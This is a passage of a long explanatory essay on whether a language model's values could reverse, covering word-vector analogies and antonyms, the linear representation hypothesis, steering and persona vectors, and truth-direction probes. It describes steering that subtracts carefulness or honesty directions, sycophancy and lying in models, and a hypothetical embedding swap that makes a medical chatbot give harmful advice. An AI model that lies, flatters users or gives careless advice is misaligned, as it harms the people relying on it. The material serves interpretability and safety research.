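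In 2018, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether developers could remove these errors. Yudkowsky expected models trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and he didn't think a realistic amount of extra computing power would eliminate them. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough model and enough data.

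The post leans toward Christiano's view because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They attacked adversarially trained classifiers and showed the altered photographs to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The alterations also changed what people saw, while random changes of the same size did not. This suggests that people share some of these classifiers' remaining weaknesses. Bartoldson and colleagues' results give each side some support. Their predicted limit is close to human performance, which fits Christiano's view, but they estimate that reaching it on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

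A commenter on the post points out that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and the correct label for each altered input. Developers assume that a slightly altered image keeps its label. They can't assume this for plans because, as another commenter notes, a small change to a business plan can decide whether the company makes a profit. People would have to judge the altered plans themselves, and their judgment may also have weak points.

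*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, criticizes the common assumption that AI systems will become robust as they become more capable. It cites game-playing systems like AlphaZero, which play far better than any human but remain highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

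## Analogy arithmetic and opposites in word vectors

If concepts correspond to directions, adding and subtracting vectors should turn one concept into another. The best-known example comes from static word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The arithmetic works less well than this example suggests, and the vectors for opposite words usually point in similar directions. The example therefore doesn't show that a similar sum would turn "honest" into "dishonest", or an honest model into a dishonest one.

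### How the arithmetic works

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two fast ways of training word vectors, now known as word2vec. In the skip-gram version, training adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words that appear nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors.

Suppose the question is "man is to woman as king is to what?" The procedure has four steps:

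1. Subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". The difference is the offset.
2. Add the offset to the vector for "king".
3. Strike "man", "woman" and "king" from the list of possible answers.
4. Choose the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result.

Mikolov and colleagues mention the third step only in parentheses, but much of the method's success depends on it.

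Their test has 19,544 questions about 14 relations, such as countries and capitals, singulars and plurals, or "big" and "biggest". One relation is called "opposite", but its examples are pairs like "ethical" and "unethical", which differ by a prefix. Only the exact word counts as correct, out of a vocabulary of 82,000. Skip-gram vectors with 640 coordinates gave the right word for 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar.

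### When the input words can be answers

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, left out the third step. In 93% of cases, the nearest word to the result was the one the offset had been added to ("king" in the example). In another 5% it was the word corresponding to "woman", so at most 2% of the answers could be right. The offset was usually too short, or pointed too far from the right direction, to make a new word the nearest.

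Even with the third step, a correct answer doesn't show that the offset produced it. Linzen ignored the offset and chose the nearest neighbor of the starting word. For plurals, this was right 70% of the time, because the nearest word to "banana" tends to be "bananas". Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the answer, was still right 45% of the time. Across all 14 relations, one set of vectors scored 60% with the full method and about 24% without the offset, so the offset helped on average.

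Linzen also asked each question backwards, going from "bananas" to "banana" instead of the reverse. This uses the same offset with its sign flipped, so if offsets were consistent, accuracy should not change. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For well-known capitals it fell from 90% to 53%, even though countries and capitals match one to one.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the main comparison with vectors trained on Google News. Allowing the input words cut accuracy from 74% to 21%. Accuracy fell less, from 75% to 47%, with a variant that multiplies cosines instead of adding them. These results are less extreme than Linzen's, but excluding the input words still accounts for a large part of the score.

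The same step distorted some well-known evidence of gender bias. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the standard method gave "nurse". It could not have given "doctor", because that was one of the input words. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words as answers, the result was "doctor". They don't dispute that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods detect more reliably.

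They also describe a study of racial bias whose researchers accidentally asked their question the wrong way round. The researchers still found an answer in the list of nearest words that seemed to confirm the stereotype, and reported that "black" is to "criminal" as "caucasian" is to "police", although their vectors had produced the opposite pairing. If people can read the same conclusion into the answers to a question and its reverse, those answers are weak evidence for it.

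### Results for other relations

The original test is weighted toward easy relations. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a larger test with 98,000 questions about 40 relations. With the input words excluded as possible answers, accuracy for a standard set of GloVe vectors was 59% on inflections such as "follow" and "followed", 26% on general knowledge, and 8% on derived words such as "home" and "homeless". They cite earlier studies that found synonyms and antonyms particularly difficult.

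Accuracy depended heavily on how close the answer already was to the starting word. A method that relies on this closeness can't work for every relation, because a word can't have its plurals, synonyms, opposites, colors and capitals all as nearest neighbors.

Offsets also vary within a relation. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using the offsets of ten other verb pairs, such as "tell" and "retell". Only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" worked. Others gave "marrying", "marries" or "fiancée". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so the failures must come from differences between the offsets.

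The vectors contain more information about relations than a single offset can recover. Rogers and colleagues also tested a method that learns from many pairs. To find "queen", it looks for a word that is close to "king" and that a trained classifier places among words for women. This method was much more accurate than the offset method, and allowing the input words as answers did not change its accuracy. It still had more difficulty finding answers that were far from the starting word.

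In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared offsets with people's judgments of how similar two relations are. Offsets captured some relations better than others. Chen and colleagues also argue that the geometry of vector spaces imposes constraints that human judgments don't follow, so better training would not remove every mismatch.

### Why analogies work at all

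Offsets still work far more often than chance, and several theories derive them from the statistics of text. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) treats each word as a list of attributes with values of +1 or −1, such as royal or not royal, male or female. Each attribute independently affects how often two words appear together. In the simplest version, having the same value of attribute *k* multiplies this rate by 1 + *s*ₖ, and having different values multiplies it by 1 − *s*ₖ.

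Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. If αₖ(*i*) is the value of attribute *k* for word *i*, then

log(actual rate / rate expected by chance) = constant + Σ γₖ αₖ(*i*) αₖ(*j*),

where γₖ = ½ log((1 + *s*ₖ) / (1 − *s*ₖ)). Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors whose coordinates are √γₖ αₖ. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe train word vectors whose dot products approximate logarithms like these, so each attribute gets its own direction.

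If we leave out the scaling and keep only royalty and maleness, "king" is (1, 1), "man" is (−1, 1), "woman" is (−1, −1) and "queen" is (1, −1). Then "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is (1 + 1 − 1, 1 − 1 − 1) = (1, −1), which is "queen".

The theory also explains why analogies still work after deleting the word pairs they seem to be learned from. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the table of word pairs. Pairs that differ only in gender make up 256 of these entries, or 0.4%. Without them, "king" and "queen" still differ in how often they appear with every other gendered word. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the entries for such pairs from a table based on Wikipedia, accuracy barely fell. In a simulation, analogies also still worked with random noise added and 85% of the words removed.

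The model leaves out a lot, including words with several unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that apply only within a category. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses the second problem with a tree of broader and narrower terms. Words close together on the tree appear together more often than expected by chance, and this excess shrinks rapidly with distance. Vectors with more dimensions can capture finer details of that pattern.

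Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the approach to concepts that vary continuously. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. From this, Karkada and colleagues derive that the vectors for the months should form a roughly circular loop, and they found it in both word vectors and language models. The loop persisted in word vectors of moderate dimension even without any sentences that mention two months.

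When months are arranged in a circle, "opposite" instead means directly across the circle. January is opposite July and April is opposite October, but the two pairs lie along perpendicular lines. Reversing the component that separates January from July would swap those two months and leave April and October where they were.

These theories are compatible with the critiques if each pair's offset combines a direction shared across the relation with a difference specific to that pair. Suppose the offsets from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" have the same length. Adding the first to "king" gives a point closer to "queen" than to "king" only if the angle between the offsets is less than 60°, or a cosine above 0.5. (This uses straight-line distance, so it only approximates a search by cosine.) In 300 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 between two offsets would be about five standard deviations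 above chance, yet the nearest word would still be "king". Linzen's result therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction, but it suggests that this direction usually accounts for less than half of an offset's squared length.

### Opposites have similar vectors

Most words that can appear near "fast", such as "car", "train" and "internet", can also appear near "slow". Since similar contexts lead to similar vectors, opposites usually have a positive cosine. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) reports a cosine of about 0.5 between "love" and "hate" in skip-gram vectors.

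A simple example shows how two words can have similar vectors and opposite meanings. Let

good = *c* + *s* and bad = *c* − *s*,

where *c* is what the words share, such as being adjectives that judge quality, and *s* is the judgment itself. Suppose that *c* is perpendicular to *s* and three times as long, with lengths of 3 and 1. The dot product of the two words is then 9 − 1 = 8, and each has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, so their cosine is 0.8. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, two words with ten equally strong attributes would have this cosine if they differed in exactly one.

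| Vector | Cosine with "bad" | Distance from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| good: *c* + *s* | 0.8 | 2 |
| good with *s* removed: *c* | 0.95 | 1 |
| good with *s* reversed: *c* − *s* | 1 | 0 |
| good with everything reversed: −*c* − *s* | −0.8 | 6 |

Negating the whole vector for "good" gives a vector three times as far from "bad" as "good" is, because it also reverses what the two words share. With ten attributes, negation would flip good to bad, adjective to non-adjective, judgment to non-judgment, and so on, and there may be no word that fits the result. To get "bad", we have to keep the shared part *c* and reverse only *s*, the part that differs.

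Cosines are poor at detecting opposites. In *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) trained skip-gram vectors on 14.5 billion tokens of web text and tested them on 2,100 word pairs, half synonyms and half antonyms. A random pair of synonyms had a higher cosine than a random pair of antonyms only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding known synonyms and antonyms to the training raised this to 90% for adjectives, 81% for verbs and 72% for nouns.

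Ordinary vectors contain some of the missing contrast, because some contexts separate opposites. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, "conception" appears with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal", while "rumor" does the reverse. In *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020) trained a small network to move synonyms together and antonyms apart, using only existing vectors as input. On pairs whose words were absent from the network's training data, a classifier correctly told synonyms from antonyms 65% to 73% of the time with the original vectors and 75% to 88% with the transformed ones. The network still placed some antonyms close together, including "give" and "receive", and "floor" and "ceiling".

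### Subtracting what opposites share

Centering "good" and "bad" on their average, *c*, leaves *s* and −*s*. Naito and colleagues turn this idea into a general formula. They define "not *w*" relative to a category, as everything in the category except *w*. If *w* accounts for a share *p* of all uses of words in the category, then

not *w* ≈ −(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × *w*,

where both vectors are measured from the category's average, weighted by how often each word appears. For example, if "good" is four times as common as "bad", the average is *c* + 0.6*s*. Relative to this, "good" is 0.4*s* and "bad" is −1.6*s*, or −4 times "good", as the formula predicts for *p* = 0.8.

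The category matters because a word can have several opposites. The opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents but "daughter" between parent and child. Naito and colleagues illustrate this with the vectors for the numbers from −9 to 9. Measured from the average of the positive numbers, 1 and 9 point in roughly opposite directions. When the average also includes the negative numbers, 1 and 9 point in similar directions, and the negative numbers lie on the other side.

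This is a useful account of what "opposite" means, but it can't be used to find opposites. In a category of two words, their deviations from the average always point in exactly opposite directions, even if the words are unrelated, like "good" and "Tuesday". In a larger category, the formula gives the average of all the other words, which need not be close to the antonym. Naito and colleagues supported the account with a derivation and the plot of number words, but did not run a large test on antonyms.

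The same caution applies to a model's average activations for careful and careless advice. These two averages are exact negatives of each other when measured from their midpoint, but this is true of the averages for any two groups of texts.

### What probes find in language models

A language model can use context to tell opposites apart, so its activations might separate them better than static vectors do. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) tested this in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and unrelated words.

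Cosine similarity did not separate antonyms from synonyms. In Pythia, the starting vectors differed modestly, but the difference disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the cosines for the different kinds of pairs became almost identical, and only a slight difference returned in Llama's last layer. This may be partly because all activations share a large component.

Diera and Scherp then put each pair into neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", and trained a probe on the resulting activations. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts which of the five kinds a pair belongs to, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows its accuracy at the best layer, on words that did not appear in its training.

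| Model | Antonyms | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 68% | 49% |
| GPT-2 | 73% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 74% |

In every model, the probe identified antonyms more easily than any other relation, although cosines could not identify them. The comparison isn't quite even, because Diera and Scherp measured the cosines without the surrounding sentences. Spelling might also help the probe, since many antonyms differ only by a prefix. But the result for Llama is strong evidence that a model can represent opposition clearly even when the vectors of opposites are close together.

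They also used a sparse autoencoder to find 256 candidate features in Llama that mattered most to how the probe classified antonyms. Adding these features to the activations for unrelated pairs raised the share of pairs for which the probe favored "antonym" by 79 percentage points. Removing them from the activations for real antonym pairs changed the probe's label from correct to incorrect in 62% of cases. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect. Diera and Scherp did not test whether these interventions changed Llama's output.

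The probe also provides less information than a value flip would require. It detects that two words in a sentence, such as "happy" and "sad", are opposites, but it doesn't identify which is better or which component of an activation we would have to reverse to get from one to the other.

### From opposite words to opposite conduct

The word vectors for two opposites can differ in a single component and be nearly the same otherwise. Reversing that component can still require a large change. In the example, a vector of length 3.16 has to change by 2, or 63% of its length. The change also has to be in the right direction, since a random change of the same length would barely affect *s*.

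The closeness of "good" and "bad" is poor evidence that a model's behavior could easily reverse. Any model that learns from ordinary text will place these words close together, whether its values are very stable or about to flip, because people use the words in similar sentences. A careful model also needs to represent "dangerous" well to warn people about danger.

Success on analogy tests is no better as evidence. These tests check whether a given word is the nearest candidate to a computed point, often after excluding words that were closer. Even a perfect offset from "honest" to "dishonest" would not show that the model uses that offset to decide how to act.

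Suppose someone swapped the starting vectors for "safe" and "dangerous" in a medical chatbot, without changing any other weights. A parent asks whether it is safe to wait until tomorrow after a child's first seizure. The chatbot processes this as a question about whether waiting is dangerous and correctly answers "yes", which the parent takes as reassurance. The swap has caused a harmful reversal, but the chatbot's disposition to give careful advice hasn't changed. If the parent asked what to do next, it would still recommend seeing a doctor today.

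## What adding or subtracting a concept direction does

Researchers can change how a chatbot behaves by adding a vector to its activations while it writes, whereas swapping the vectors for "safe" and "dangerous" changes what it reads. Subtracting a vector can reverse a simple property, such as the gender of the next word. It would also make a careful model careless if careful and careless advice lay at opposite ends of a line in activation space. With character traits, though, subtraction more often just reduces the trait, and on some inputs the behavior shifts in the wrong direction.

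### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses has its own direction, from a weak form, in which some features do. The strong form is false, because some features form circles or spirals. The weak form has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, since a failure for one concept in one model doesn't rule out the others. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

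The effect of adding a concept direction depends a lot on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify pieces as black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes trained to classify them as "mine" or "yours" were right 99% of the time. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so adding the same "mine" vector shifts the network's representation of a piece toward black in the first case and toward white in the second.

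In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three things "linear" can mean. It can mean that pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" all differ by the same direction, that a linear probe can detect the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. They prove that these properties are connected in a model's last layer, where dot products with the unembedding vectors determine the next word.

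Adding the vector we use to measure a concept may change other concepts too. Suppose we measure carefulness by an activation's dot product with (1, 0) and politeness by its dot product with (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both measurements by 1. To raise carefulness alone by 1, we have to add (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the politeness direction.

Angles between concepts are also less meaningful than they look. As with the stretched coordinate, we can apply any invertible linear transformation to the word vectors and compensate for it in the activations without changing the model's outputs. One such transformation leaves the direction (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (−1, 0.1). The cosine between the two falls from 0 to −0.995, so two unrelated concepts now look almost like opposites. Only exact opposites always keep their angle, because a transformation that moves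 *v* to *u* also moves −*v* to −*u*.

Park and colleagues propose measuring angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, come out perpendicular. Their formula for the adjusted dot product of *u* and *v* is

*u*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *v*,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. This amounts to rescaling the space until those vectors vary equally in every direction. They tested it on 27 concepts in Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and most pairs were nearly perpendicular.

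That result is weaker than it seems, because rescaling raises the effective dimension to 4,096, where even random directions are nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues raise this objection, and the forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

Interventions provide better evidence. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king" and the fourth most likely was "queen". As Park and colleagues added more of the male-to-female vector to the activation, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five. The vector did not affect the choice between "king" and "King", so it changed gender without changing capitalization.

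### Why training produces directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why learning to predict the next word leads models to represent concepts as directions. They treat each word as a combination of concepts that are either on or off.

The first reason concerns contexts that leave a concept open. If *f* is the final activation and *g* stands for a word's unembedding vector, then

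log (probability of "queen" / probability of "king") = *f* · (*g*(queen) − *g*(king)).

Suppose this ratio equals the one for "woman" and "man" in every context that doesn't settle the gender. The two differences then have the same dot product with every activation from those contexts, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those activations.

The second reason concerns contexts that do settle the gender. After "Her Majesty the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero, which requires a very large dot product. Training can always reduce the error further by increasing that dot product. Jiang and colleagues prove for a simplified version of the problem that, as gradient descent does this, it turns all the differences for one concept toward the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between these differences was above 0.97.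 In Llama 2, differences for the same concept were only partly aligned.

They also find that gradient descent tends to make unrelated concepts perpendicular by the ordinary measure of angle. So the training method may give the angles some meaning, even though the outputs alone don't determine them.

Lee and colleagues note that these proofs cover only the last layer, while most steering happens in the middle of the network. The proofs also assume that each concept has exactly two values, and therefore an opposite. Many concepts have no opposite, and Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give the example of whether a text is about an animal. We can subtract an "animal" vector from an activation, but there is no particular subject the text should then be about.

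### Computing a vector and choosing its sign

In the middle layers, the usual recipe is the difference between two group averages described earlier, known as the difference of means:

*s* = (average with the behavior) − (average without it).

To steer a model, researchers add λ*s* to the activation as it writes each token, where the number λ sets the strength.

The sign of *s* is a labeling convention, because nothing in the model marks one end of the line as positive. Swapping the names of the two groups turns *s* into −*s*, so adding a carelessness vector is the same as subtracting the carefulness vector computed from the same data. Park and colleagues fix the sign by giving each concept an order, such as male to female.

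The comparison group determines what lies at the other end of the line. As Braun explains, researchers contrast a behavior with either its opposite or its absence. If we measure positions along *s* so that the average careful answer is at 1 and the comparison group's average is at −1, subtracting *s* moves an average careful answer to −1. That point represents careless advice if the comparison group gave careless advice, or the absence of advice if it gave none. Subtracting 2*s* moves the answer to −3, far from both averages, and we can't tell from the averages what the model will do there.

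### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers instruct a model to show the trait in some answers and avoid it in others, and average the activations over each answer's tokens. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, found that when fine-tuning changed a model's traits, its activations also shifted along the matching persona vectors. The vectors can therefore be used to measure changes in a trait as well as to steer it.

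*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports results for several chat models that showed unwanted traits at rates of 4% to 34% before steering. Subtracting the trait directions while the models generated text brought every rate below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% in every case except hallucination (making things up) in a Llama model, where it fell to 40%. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

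The same audit tested preventative steering, which uses the opposite sign. Developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait, and remove the vector afterwards. Fine-tuning on data exhibiting the traits raised their rates to 89–100%. Preventative steering lowered these rates only partly, but it did not harm coherence. Adding an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning can therefore reduce that trait in the final model.

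Steering one trait can also change others. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a similarity of 0.60. Adding the nervousness vector also made the model more careless, but the increase in carelessness was only 18% of the increase in nervousness. If the side effect were proportional to the similarity between the vectors, it would have been about 60%. Persona vectors may also overlap with directions that affect whether a model refuses requests.

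*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) divides traits into those that models show by default, those that steering can bring out, and those for which the standard method finds no usable direction. It rejects treating persona vectors as sliders that move each trait up or down. Even where the standard method failed, a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked, so failing to find a direction is weak evidence that a model lacks one.

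### Truth and negation

The clearest example of an apparent sign flip involves true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark altered a model's activations so that it treated false statements as true and vice versa, according to IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI. Directions computed as differences of means influenced the model's output more than those from other kinds of probe.

However, a truth direction can fail on negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler) attributes this to a second direction. The first direction, *t*, tracks whether a statement is true. The sign along the second, *p*, depends on both whether the statement is true and whether it is negated.

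| Statement | True? | Sign along *t* | Sign along *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | + | + |
| Rome is the capital of France | No | − | − |
| Rome is not the capital of France | Yes | + | − |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | − | + |

The sign along *p* matches whether each statement would be true without the word "not". In statements without "not", the signs along *t* and *p* always agree, so a probe trained only on those statements can't separate the two directions, and the difference of means gives *t* + *p*.

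Suppose *t* and *p* are perpendicular. On a true negated statement, whose activation contains *t* − *p*, the probe's reading is

(*t* + *p*) · (*t* − *p*) = |*t*|² − |*p*|².

On a false negated statement, the reading has the same size and the opposite sign. The probe works if *t* is longer than *p*, but if *p* is longer, it gets every negated statement backwards, even though the activations separate true from false perfectly. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels *p* and leaves *t*.

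*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports complete reversals of this kind. Probes trained on plain facts were almost perfect on other plain facts from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked nearly every false negated statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. We would expect this pattern if *p* dominates early and *t* later. The early layers may already connect Paris with France but not yet have combined that with "not".

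A researcher who worked on *Truth is Universal* commented on the forum post *Iterative Refinement Stages of Lying in LLMs* that a classifier trained without negation would not generalize to negated statements. The middle-layer results show that this claim is too broad. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

The detector in *Truth is Universal* used both directions to distinguish simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and to detect more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The two directions appeared in several models, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

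In the early layers, then, the probe's reading changes sign but the model's representation of the facts does not. Editing a model with that probe could also have the opposite of the intended effect. Where *p* is longer than *t*, subtracting *t* + *p* would push plain statements toward "false" but negated ones toward "true".

Like the planted medical misinformation described earlier, even a successful edit of this kind only gives the model a false belief and does not flip its values.

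### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. Braun tested 36 behaviors in the chat version of Llama 2, computing a vector for each from 250 pairs of examples and adding it while the model answered 500 new questions. Each question had two possible answers, one of which matched the behavior. On about a third of the questions, the vector made the matching answer less likely relative to the other. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors. Not all of these shifts reversed the model's behavior, because a question was counted even if the model's preferred answer stayed the same.

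Every question received the same vector, so every activation moved by the same amount in the same direction. Differences in its effect between questions must come from how the later layers processed the change. For a small change, the effect is the dot product of *s* with the direction that most favors the matching answer on that question. If the angle between them is more than 90°, adding *s* makes the matching answer less likely, and subtracting *s* makes it more likely. Suppose adding a vector for honesty made the honest answer less likely on a third of questions. Subtracting a little of it would then make the honest answer more likely on those questions, so reversing the sign would not produce a consistently dishonest model.

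Braun found two geometric signs that a behavior would be easy to steer. One is that the differences from separate pairs of examples point in similar directions. Because *s* is the average of these differences, it is short when they point in many directions and partly cancel out. A typical difference was about twice as long as *s* for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had equal length, these ratios would mean average cosines with *s* of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even for the least steerable behaviors, the agreement was well above chance, since 500 unrelated differences would typically be about 22 times as long as their average.

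The other sign is how well *s* separates the two groups of examples, measured by the distance between their averages relative to the spread within each group. Steering was less reliable the more the groups overlapped along *s*.

A shortage of data doesn't explain the failures, because for most behaviors the vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the one from 500 pairs. Braun attributes the failures to the method, arguing that adding one fixed vector is too simple a change for behaviors that the model represents differently in different contexts. That interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is correlational.

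The tests may also be part of the problem. Braun describes earlier work in which Tan and colleagues found that models favor certain answer labels, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question. They also found that behaviors that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in another.

### Predicting the effect of a vector

Adding a concept's vector at a layer may do nothing even if the model represents the concept there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) identifies better layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. If the logit lens gives the right answer, the concept already lines up with the output, and adding a difference-of-means vector should work. If only a more flexible trained network can recover the answer, the information is present in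 a form that simple steering can't use. If neither can recover it, no steering method should work at that layer.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the trained network could continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" with 91% accuracy from layer 5. The logit lens got none right before layer 18. In another test, Billa tried to change the answer "London" to "Paris". Steering in the middle layer, a common default, had no effect, but steering in the layer indicated by the logit lens worked.

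Across 24 concepts with two values each, logit lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering strength in five models. Continents were easy to steer, and in Llama-8B the vector raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points. Whether a number is odd or even was almost impossible to steer, with a typical change of less than one point.

These correlations are strong, but every answer was a single token. The correlation was only 0.18 when Billa compared concepts with different kinds of questions and numbers of answers. The best layer may also differ for broader properties, since Lee and colleagues cite studies in which steering sentiment worked best in the middle layers.

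Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, doubt that anyone can predict the result for an individual input. They assume that concepts have overlapping directions. For each input, they draw an axis from the current activation to one that would express the target concept fluently. This axis is the sum of contributions from several concepts, and the parts of those contributions perpendicular to the axis cancel out.

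Suppose the target concept contributes (1, 1) and another concept contributes (1, −1). Their sum is (2, 0), so the axis is horizontal. The steering vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) both have a cosine of 0.97 with the axis, but the first contains 1.25 units of the target concept and 0.75 of the other, and the second contains the reverse. Under the hypothesis, the first should bring out the target concept more easily.

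An observer who knows only the axis can't tell which of the two vectors is better. If the target concept had contributed (1, −1) and the other concept (1, 1), the axis would be the same, but the second vector would be better. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this. We can calculate how far a steering vector departs from the axis, but not whether the departure helps or hurts. They report evidence for the structure across 100 concepts and several models.

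Gao and colleagues are right that some overlap is unavoidable when there are more concepts than dimensions, but the earlier superposition calculation shows that the overlaps could be tiny. Experiments would have to determine whether real overlaps are large enough to make steering unpredictable. Gao and colleagues also cite work in which the separation of the two groups, one of Braun's two signs, did not consistently predict whether steering succeeded.

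### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts, including several listed by Lee and colleagues, have no single direction to add or subtract. The days of the week form a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In three other models, the numbers used in addition form a spiral. A different type of network stores a token's position in onion-like layers, so distance from the center matters as well as direction.

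On a circle, adding a vector can have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at about 51°. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves Monday one day later. But adding the same vector to Thursday, at about 154°, gives a point at about 136°, which is 18° back toward Wednesday. Subtracting it from Thursday gives a point at about 214°, close to Friday at 206°.

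A difference of means gives no direction here, because the seven steps from each day to the next cancel exactly and their average, *s*, is zero. A model could still move from day to day by rotating around the circle. A curved arrangement like this is one possible cause when individual differences disagree as much as they do for Braun's least steerable behaviors.

Nobody knows whether values such as honesty or care have a similar structure. If they do, a model could still reverse them, but not by adding the same vector everywhere.

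### Less of a trait, its opposite, or nonsense

Subtracting a carefulness vector from a medical chatbot could make it less careful, make it argue fluently for careless advice, or garble its text. Only arguing for careless advice could be a value flip, and many experiments can't distinguish it from the other two results.

In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers add and subtract vectors while a model plays economic games. Another language model rates each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers also record decisions, such as how much money the model shares. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compares adding a vector to a neutral model with subtracting it from a model whose instructions call for the trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tests the effect of adding increasing amounts of a vector. The table shows which results each experiment could detect.

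| Work | Intervention | Less of the trait | The opposite | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* | Suppressing traits in ordinary chat models | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Steering at the Source* | Adding and subtracting | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Persona Vectors in Games* | Adding and subtracting | Yes | Partly, through decisions | No |
| Braun | Adding and subtracting | Yes | Partly, through a choice of two answers | No |
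| *What Can We Actually Steer?* | Adding only | No | No | Yes |

Ratings of a trait can't detect its opposite because they stop at zero. If a model scores 0 for sycophancy, it might be giving balanced answers or contradicting users whatever they say. The low rates in the persona audit therefore show that subtraction removed most of the traits, but not that it produced their opposites.

A choice between two answers can reveal a reversal, but the model has to choose one even if the vector has ruined its ability to write. Decisions in games are more informative but still somewhat ambiguous. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another. A model that shares nothing after researchers subtract a generosity vector might be selfish or just indifferent to the other player. To detect hostility, the game would need to let the model give up some of its own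 money to make the other player poorer.

Some incoherence comes from how researchers apply a vector. In *Steering at the Source*, changing only the few attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) most closely linked to a humorous persona gave the best control of that persona. It also kept the text more coherent than changing the whole residual stream at that point. A more precise method might therefore reverse a model's values fluently even if another method makes the model incoherent.

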